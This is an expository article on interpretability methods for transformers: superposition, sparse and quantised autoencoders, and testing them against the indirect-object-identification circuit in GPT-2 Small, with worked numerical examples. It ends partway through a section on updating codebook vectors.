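# Finding interpretable features in transformer activations with sparse and quantised autoencoders

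## What is inside a transformer, and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output, in terms of internal parts that a person can describe. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers and reworks those lists many times before it produces a word. The numbers have no labels, so researchers look for units that recur across many inputs and represent something recognisable. One common tool is the autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to compress the transformer's internal numbers and rebuild them from the compressed form. When the compressed form can use only a few units from a fixed set, some of those units match properties of the text, such as that a name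 has appeared before, without anyone specifying the properties in advance. But a unit can match a property without the transformer using it, so the units need testing. One demanding test compares them with behaviours whose inner workings researchers had already traced by other means.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it heavily because they know its insides unusually well. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later part of the model takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, which researchers call "reading from" and "writing to"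 the stream. Because no part overwrites the stream, it works as a shared memory (Sawant and Krejčí, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026), and researchers can examine what each part contributed.

The model has 12 layers, and each layer works in two stages. The first stage consists of 12 attention heads, so the whole model has 144. A head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a query at the receiving position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including that one. Each of these is a vector of 64 numbers. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets, and the shares sum to 1. The head then adds up the values, weighted by these shares, and writes the result to the stream at the receiving position. Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, while values determine what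 information moves. Heads are usually named by layer and number, both counted from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block follows the heads and works on each position separately. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the block adds a weighted combination of the results to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

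An activation is the vector that any of these parts produces for one token. An autoencoder can work on the stream, the neurons of an MLP block or the output of a head.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small one-layer transformer in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

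The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. In symbols:

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

Here x is the activation, each fⱼ is the fixed direction of one feature, and aⱼ is the non-negative strength of that feature on the current input. There may be far more features than x has dimensions, but the sum is sparse, meaning nearly all the aⱼ are zero on any one input. In practice the sum only approximates x.

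The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions in any larger set must overlap and interfere. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse enough that they seldom occur together. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is active, with strength 1, then measuring x along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and setting negative values to zero leaves the right features, but each at half its strength.

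Small networks learn such arrangements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra of feature directions in simple trained networks, but cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues also leave open whether models are really composed of features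 or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Autoencoders

If the sum above is right, we need to find the directions fⱼ, which are not known in advance. An autoencoder can search for them. Its encoder turns an activation into an intermediate description, called the bottleneck, and its decoder turns that description back into an activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. Any structure the autoencoder reveals comes from a restriction on the bottleneck, because without one the network could simply copy its input.

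A sparse bottleneck usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, but only a few can be active at once. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's strength and adds the results, as in the superposition formula. A quantised bottleneck replaces the vector with one or a few entries from a finite codebook. Each code is either used or not, with no strength attached, so information is lost when a property comes in degrees. The loss may be small when a property is either present or absent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) argue in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the indirect object task is of this kind, since a name in a sentence is either repeated or not.

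### The indirect object task

Makelov and colleagues also say that autoencoders are hard to judge mainly because there is no list of a model's true features to compare their units with. A published circuit can partly make up for this. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. If researchers have worked out a circuit from other evidence, they can check whether an autoencoder's units point to the same components. Circuits have been published for a few behaviours, including comparing years and completing Python docstrings. The standard example is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 Small, described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Its task is the most replicated in the literature on circuit discovery, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for such work.

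The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to", the model should continue with "John". John is the indirect object (IO) and Mary, the repeated name, is the subject (S). Four positions in the sentence also have labels: S1 is the first "Mary", S1+1 is the token after it ("went"), S2 is the second "Mary", and END is the last token ("to"). A simple solution is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

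Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of them. The measure is useful here because the stream is a sum, so each component adds a roughly separate amount to the difference, and even contributions too small to change the answer can be detected. It also ignores components that raise both names equally. A positive logit difference does not guarantee that the correct name is the model's top prediction, because a third token can outscore both names. On a similar set of sentences, Makelov and colleagues found that the correct name outscored the wrong one in about 99% of cases but was the top prediction in only about 91%.

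### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find which components matter by interfering with them while the model runs, most simply through ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences share, such as grammar, and removes the information about which name repeats. Setting the output to zero would instead give later parts of the model an arbitrary value that they never normally receive.

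Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is more selective. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the second prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value and records how the logit difference changes. Repeating this for every component shows where in the model the difference between the prompts matters.

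Copying activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. If two heads do the same job and either alone is enough, corrupting one has no effect, and an experimenter who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the output needs both heads together, restoring one in a corrupted run achieves nothing, although corrupting either in a clean run does damage. Patching can also reveal only the components that deal with whatever differs between the two prompts. If the second prompt has other names but the same pattern of repetition, patching will find where the model represents the names and will largely miss the heads that detect a repeat.

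Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer variant, path patching, in which a head's changed output reaches only one chosen later component while the other heads keep their original values. They used it to work backwards from the logits, looking at each step for the heads that fed into those they had just found.

### The heads of the circuit

The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes. It is easier to follow in the order the model runs it, from the names to the answer.

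At the second "Mary", duplicate token heads attend to the first "Mary" and record its position. Previous token heads and induction heads provide similar information by a second route. At "went", previous token heads record that the preceding token was "Mary". Induction heads at the second "Mary" match that record and attend to "went". In other contexts, induction heads continue repeated sequences by predicting that whatever followed a token before will follow it again. Here their output is another signal that the name is a repeat, though the paper leaves open how this works in detail.

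S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". On average, they give about half of their attention to the second "Mary" and move information from that position into the queries of the name mover heads. This information includes which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and both parts lower the name movers' attention to "Mary". The name movers therefore attend mainly to "John", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to into the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each name mover's value and output weights. The input name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

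The remaining two classes are negative and backup name mover heads. Negative name mover heads also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. The researchers guess that this hedges the prediction and so limits the loss when it is wrong. Later work by McDougall and colleagues identified one of these heads, 10.7, as a copy-suppression head, a label that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also uses. The researchers found backup name mover heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

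The following table lists the reference circuit by layer, with the position at which each class acts.

| Layer | Heads | Class and position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.10 | duplicate token (S2) | 2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | previous token (S1+1) | 1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | duplicate token (S2) | 1 |
| 4 | 4.11 | previous token (S1+1) | 1 |
| 5 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | induction (S2) | 3 |
| 6 | 6.9 | induction (S2) | 1 |
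| 7 | 7.3, 7.9 | S-inhibition (END) | 2 |
| 8 | 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition (END) | 2 |
| 9 | 9.6, 9.9 | name mover (END) | 2 |
| 9 | 9.0, 9.7 | backup name mover (END) | 2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | name mover (END) | 1 |
| 10 | 10.7 | negative name mover (END) | 1 |
| 10 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | backup name mover (END) | 4 |
| 11 | 11.10 | negative name mover (END) | 1 |
| 11 | 11.2, 11.9 | backup name mover (END) | 2 |

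### How good an answer key it is

With every other head ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. That is a good score, but deciding which heads belong in the circuit is partly a judgement call. The eight backup heads are those that passed a 2% threshold and belonged to no other class, a choice that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. They label heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because their attention patterns are blurred. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use. The circuit contains no MLP blocks, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer makes the logit difference negative.

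GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name in a little under 1% of IOI sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the 26 heads in the published circuit make the same choices as the full model. Under mean ablation, they agreed on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. In a separate set of sentences, adding back omitted heads at 63 selected positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers barely changed. The published circuit therefore explains how the model gets the right name, and a head outside the circuit that an autoencoder flags is not necessarily a false positive.

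The class names also deserve some caution. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in another model, Pythia-160M, a previous token head, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that the previous token received its highest attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary text samples. Circuit diagrams depend on the assumption that a head's measured effect stays the same when an earlier head changes, which patching one head at a time generally cannot check. This assumption held up well for one link in the IOI circuit, between an S-inhibition head and a name mover, when Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested it in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. With the name mover's output held fixed, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat the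 result as exploratory.

### Three claims about a code

Suppose that a quantised autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small has a code that appears whenever a name occurs for the second time. We would need separate tests to show that the code correlates with repeated names, that editing it changes the model's output, and that the model itself uses the code's information to pick the right name.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. The test is to count how often the code appears in fresh sentences with a repeated name and in closely similar sentences without one. If it appears much more often in the first group, the activation contains information about the repetition, but later parts of the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places most labels for autoencoder units at this level, because they predict when a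 unit is active but leave its causal role unconfirmed.

Testing the claim about editing requires an intervention, such as replacing the code with another and measuring the logit difference. The result holds for the prompts and edits that the experimenter tried. The edit should also be compared with others of similar size, since a large enough change to almost any activation will disturb the output. Even a higher logit difference can be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in a corrupted run, where the model favours the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by making the model less certain of that name.

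The strongest claim is that the model uses the information. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding holds that a system represents something only if it uses the information in its activations to perform the task, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out as her "use criterion". Evidence of use has to show that later components use the information when the model runs normally, and that the output changes in the specific way the proposed procedure predicts. Wang and colleagues came close to this for the S-inhibition heads. They took the heads' outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped places and patched them into the original sentences. The patched outputs carried the wrong information about position but the right information about which name repeats. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the repeated name, as expected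 if the name movers rely on the position signal to decide which name to avoid.

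## Collecting activations and training a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder can only find features that vary in its training activations, so before training, the researcher has to choose which part of the transformer to record and which text to run through it.

### Which activations to record

A dictionary trained on the residual stream can pick up a feature no matter which earlier component wrote it, but it therefore reveals little about where the feature came from. At the final "to" of an IOI sentence, the stream after layer 8 contains the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads mixed with everything else. A latent that tracked the repeated name there would show that the information was present, but not which head wrote it.

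Recording what one attention layer or MLP block adds to the stream narrows a feature's source to that layer, and recording a single head's output narrows it to that head. Researchers can then compare a latent trained on the output of head 7.9, for example, directly with that head's role in the reference circuit. However, several heads may share one feature, and each head's dictionary then shows only part of it. Covering every head also takes 144 autoencoders, compared with 12 for the stream after each layer.

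A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a block's output from its input through a layer of sparse latents. It approximates what the block computes, whereas an autoencoder describes what an activation contains. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They also point out that a search for a feature may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong site.

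The scale of the recorded numbers matters too, because training minimises squared error. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied the final step that turns activations into logits. This step stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction 100 times as much as another, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much squared error after the step as an equally large original error in the second. An autoencoder trained on the stretched activations will therefore concentrate on the first direction, although stretching doesn't change the information they contain.

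### Which text to use

Most dictionaries are learned from activations on broad text, which exposes the autoencoder to many features, including rare ones. Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept the activation vectors for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the vectors so that every training batch mixed many passages, and they never used the same vector twice, which they found important for good results.

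Training on prompts from a single task takes far less data, and every example contains the behaviour of interest. But the autoencoder may not learn a latent for the feature the researcher is looking for. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so the autoencoder can store "a name has been repeated" as a constant instead of using a latent for it. The training set therefore also has to include similar sentences without a repeated name.

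The researcher must then choose whether to use activations from single positions or their average over the text. In the 14-token example sentence about John and Mary, a feature present only at the second "Mary" keeps a fourteenth of its strength in the average. The average is also less sparse. If each token has 50 active latents, describing all 14 together could take up to 700. Averages can be useful for properties of a whole text, such as its topic, but separate positions are better for studying a circuit whose heads act at particular positions.

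### Using a released dictionary

Training dictionaries for every layer of a large model is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *Gemma Scope* for publishing a full set for two of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. Several such sets now exist, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them. The right-hand column gives the rule that limits the number of active latents, explained below.

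| Set | Models | Sites, at every layer | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | stream only | TopK |

Using a released set also means accepting its makers' choice of models and training text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes dictionaries for seven models. Six are base models, which have had no instruction training, so their dictionaries may fit the chat versions less well. The training text for both Gemma sets and Qwen-Scope is private, so it is hard to check whether a missing feature was simply rare in the data. None of the four sets covers GPT-2 Small, so a comparison with the IOI circuit needs a dictionary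 from elsewhere.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the autoencoder have m latents. The standard design is:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_d, takes one weighted sum per latent, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which is all that ReLU does. The result z lists the strengths of the m latents. The decoder uses these strengths to combine the latents' directions, which are the columns of W_d, and restores the offset. In the original version, training minimises:

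L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the latents multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets. The directions must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

This encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the sparsest description of a vector is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger search methods partly because they take more compute and partly because they might recover features that the transformer itself could not access. They also let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's. When two features have similar directions, the encoder can tilt its weights away from the overlap so that one feature does not activate the other's latent.

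A small example shows what the penalty does. Take x = (2, 1), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), no offset, and λ = 0.5. The loss is

(2 − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)² + 0.5(z₁ + z₂)

Setting the derivative for each latent to zero gives z₁ = 1.75 and z₂ = 0.75. Strengths of 2 and 1 would give an exact reconstruction, but with a loss of 1.5, compared with 1.375 for the shrunken values. Each latent shrinks by λ/2 = 0.25 regardless of its size, which is a quarter of the weaker latent's strength and an eighth of the stronger one's.

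Both latents are still active, so the penalty has not yet made the description sparser. Reducing the second to zero requires λ = 2, which also reduces the first to 1. The reconstruction is then (1, 0), with a squared error of 2. Keeping the first latent at 2 and setting the second to zero would give (2, 0), with a squared error of 1.

### Ways to enforce sparsity

Most later designs try to avoid this shrinkage. Gated autoencoders do so by computing whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. TopK autoencoders have no penalty on strength. They keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, as in the last step of the example. This also lets the researcher set L0 directly, whereas the L1 method requires trying several values of λ to see what L0 each produces.

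TopK gives every token the same number of latents, even though some activations are more complicated than others. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. For example, suppose the latents have strengths (2, 1.8) for one input and (0.4, 0.3) for another, and the average is set to one latent per input. TopK keeps 2 and 0.4, for a total squared error of 3.33. BatchTopK keeps 2 and 1.8, which reduces the error to 0.25 but leaves the second input with no active latents. Because the latents kept for an input depend on the rest of its batch, researchers replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training.

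JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The number of active latents can then vary between inputs without any comparison across a batch, although training again needs a separate sparsity penalty. Lamsiyah and colleagues find that none of these rules is clearly best, because BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B.

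Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to keep general latents from splitting into specific ones as a dictionary grows. They train nested dictionaries together. For example, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. The smallest dictionary has no room for narrow features, so its latents have to stay general. Designers can combine this nesting with a sparsity rule, usually BatchTopK.

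Dropping the L1 penalty also has a drawback, because the penalty helps to choose between different descriptions of the same vector. The vector (2, 0) can come from one latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 2. It can also come from two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5/3, whose vertical parts cancel. Both descriptions are exact, so the TopK reconstruction loss is the same for either if k is at least 2. The L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, because its total strength is 2 rather than 3.33. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found such cancelling groups in the TopK dictionaries of ten language models. These latents can look important under ablation, because removing one upsets the cancellation.

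### The first demonstrations

Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study established much of this method. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

*Towards Monosemanticity* examined a few latents in detail rather than treating low reconstruction error as proof of success. For each one, it tried to show that the latent was active mainly in one context, that it was usually active when that context occurred, that it affected the output in a way that fit the context, that no single neuron did the same job, and that a similar latent appeared in a second transformer trained from a different random start. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those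 on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which was separate evidence because the autoencoder had never been trained on the model's outputs. The closest match in the second transformer had a correlation of 0.91 with this latent.

The researchers chose these latents because they were easy to check. To see whether the rest were also interpretable, one of the researchers scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score, out of 14, was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons. The researchers also replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's output. This increased the prediction loss by 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so they reported that the dictionary recovered 79% of the block's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They considered such percentages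 too generous, because a model with its MLP block switched off is an especially poor baseline.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They used L1 autoencoders, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder, on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. When they patched latents between IOI sentences with different indirect objects, they needed fewer patches to change the output by a given amount than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This was evidence that editing the latents works, but it did not show that the model computes with them. In Pythia-70M, the latents were more interpretable than features from other methods, but this advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last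 layer.

By 2026, dictionaries were much larger. Qwen-Scope includes dictionaries of about 80,000 latents for each of the 64 layers of a model with 27 billion parameters. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, note that dictionaries now often contain hundreds of thousands or millions of latents, and argue that the main difficulty is now finding the interesting features rather than learning them. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have largely replaced the plain L1 design. Researchers also know much more about how a dictionary can be flawed despite good summary statistics.

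### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating early in training and never recover, because a latent that is always zero receives no gradient. Likely causes include a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small and repetitive data. In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents were silent on all of 100 million test tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these were interpretable. The two groups made up 11% of the dictionary.

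Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they found the latents that had not activated in the last 12,500 steps and pointed each one toward an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Later designs mostly use an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones have missed. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this loss removes almost all dead latents by the end of training, and Qwen-Scope reports a similar result.

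The number of dead latents depends on how "dead" is defined. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls a latent dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens, so a latent for a feature that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead. A low number of dead latents also doesn't guarantee quality, since a latent can activate often and still be meaningless.

### Splitting and absorption

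As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents may replace one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in their dictionary of 512 latents, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in the one of 16,384. One of the three was active on single digits within base64 text. A larger dictionary had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

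Feature splitting need not be a problem if the pieces are easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one Gemma Scope dictionary had separate latents for tokens beginning with lowercase and uppercase L. They detected such cases by training a simple classifier on the best latent and then on the best two. A large jump in accuracy suggests that the concept has split.

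Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but inactive on "short", although the model could spell "short". A latent for the word "short" represented the first letter instead. Its direction matched the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as closely as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

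Training for sparsity causes this. Suppose that g, the direction for "starts with S", and s, the direction for "short", are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "short" is g + s. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs two active latents, with a total strength of 2, to reconstruct it. A single latent in the direction (g + s)/√2 reconstructs it exactly with a strength of about 1.41. The latent for g can then stay inactive on "short" if its encoder has a negative weight for s. Reconstruction is still perfect and both L0 and the L1 penalty are lower, but the latent for g now means "starts with S, except for short".

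Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. An inactive latent therefore does not show that a feature is absent, which limits its use as a detector. Matryoshka designs reduce the problem without eliminating it. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) scored these designs on a scale where 100 means no absorption. On Pythia-160M, the score was 86.1 at an L0 of 20 and 97.4 at an L0 of 160. Replacing 30% of the training tokens with "..." broke up some of the co-occurrences that cause absorption and raised the score at an L0 of 20 to 88.5, while explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3%. The gains were less consistent at higher L0, and on Gemma-2-2B the masking made absorption slightly worse at an L0 of 80 and 160.

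### A badly chosen L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0, the number of active latents, to the wrong value corrupts the latents themselves. Researchers had long treated the choice as a preference between simpler descriptions, which need fewer active latents, and better reconstructions, which need more. If L0 is too low, the autoencoder cannot give every active feature its own latent, so it mixes features that tend to occur together and subtracts features that tend not to. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

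They demonstrated this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder given the correct directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves the autoencoder away from the correct directions even if it starts with them. Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. Starting high and lowering L0 during training worked, while starting low and raising it left many latents wrong, so it is safer to start too high when the right value is uncertain.

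In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the decoder's directions are, since they overlap more when latents mix features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near an L0 of 200. By this measure, many released dictionaries are too sparse. For example, the standard Gemma Scope dictionaries, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses, have an L0 of about 100.

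The figure of 200 is not a general rule. In earlier work on first letters, also in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The two studies used different dictionaries and different tests, and the overlap measure is better at ruling out very low values than at picking the best one. It therefore makes sense to train autoencoders at several L0 values and compare them on labelled concepts.

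### What low reconstruction error means

The usual summary of reconstruction is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A low value shows that the latents miss much of what is in the activations. A high value shows that the latents together preserve most of the variation, but not that any one of them matches a feature. Absorption doesn't harm reconstruction, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment the wrong dictionary had lower error than the correct one.

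Explained variance can be high even when an autoencoder misses much of the content. Many transformers produce a few enormous values, often at the first token, which help to control attention, so most of the variance in the residual stream can lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that this direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2. If an autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly but misses 14% of the remaining 3%, it misses only 0.42% of the total, so its explained variance is 99.6%, which is about what they measured. Their most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

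Leaving out the first token solves the problem in only some models. It reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan instead remove the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This cut the error in the remaining variance by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. Even without retraining, a researcher can report explained variance separately for everything outside the dominant direction.

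Squared error also doesn't distinguish between information the model uses and information it ignores. Researchers therefore replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions get worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that, at an L0 of 128, TopK reconstructions worsened predictions less than those of other designs with the same squared error. For the IOI task, the equivalent test is whether the replacement preserves the logit difference. If it doesn't, the dictionary has lost information the circuit uses, even if its explained variance is high.

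## Training an autoencoder with a quantised bottleneck

The simplest quantised autoencoder describes each activation with a single integer, the index of a code. This technique, vector quantisation, comes from data compression. The version with a trained encoder and decoder, called a VQ-VAE, dates from 2017, and its early uses included images and speech.

### Choosing the nearest code

The encoder turns the activation x into a vector z. The codebook holds K vectors, e₁ to e_K, and the quantiser replaces z with the nearest one:

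q = eⱼ, where j minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖²

The decoder then rebuilds x from q.

If the encoder and decoder simply copy their inputs, the quantiser receives x = (2, 1) from the previous section unchanged. With codes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), the squared distances are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the quantiser picks (1.5, 1.5). The vector (4, 2) has the same direction but twice the strength. Its squared distances are 8, 16 and 6.5, so it gets the same code and reconstruction. The quantiser loses the difference in strength, whereas a sparse autoencoder could use the same latents for both vectors and double their strengths for the second.

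### Training through a discrete choice

A small change in the encoder's output z usually leaves the nearest code, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged. The gradient with respect to z is then zero, so the encoder cannot learn from it. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the quantiser as the identity function during the backward pass and copies the gradient at its output q to z unchanged.

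In the example, the gradient of the squared error at the reconstruction is 2(x̂ − x) = (−1, 1). The reconstruction (1.5, 1.5) is too small in the first number and too large in the second, so gradient descent raises the first number in z and lowers the second. But once z passes (2.125, 0.875), the nearest code becomes (2, 0), and the squared error rises from 0.5 to 1. The estimator is an approximation that ignores where the other codes are.

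A second term in the loss, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's output close to the code it has been using:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z − sg(q)‖²

Here sg means "stop gradient". Training treats q as a constant, so this term moves z toward the code without moving the code. At z = (2, 1), its gradient is β(1, −1), which opposes the straight-through gradient. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.25 in its method, VQLC. In the example, that would weaken the initial push on z by a quarter. A β above 0.8 would stop z before it reached the boundary.

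### Moving the codes

The codes have to move as well. Gradient descent can do this, but many implementations use a moving average of the vectors assigned to each code. For code j, they keep a running count nⱼ and a running sum mⱼ, and update both after every batch:

nⱼ ← λnⱼ + (1 − λ) × (number of vectors assigned to code j)

mⱼ ← λmⱼ + (1 − λ) × (sum of those vectors)

eⱼ = mⱼ/nⱼ

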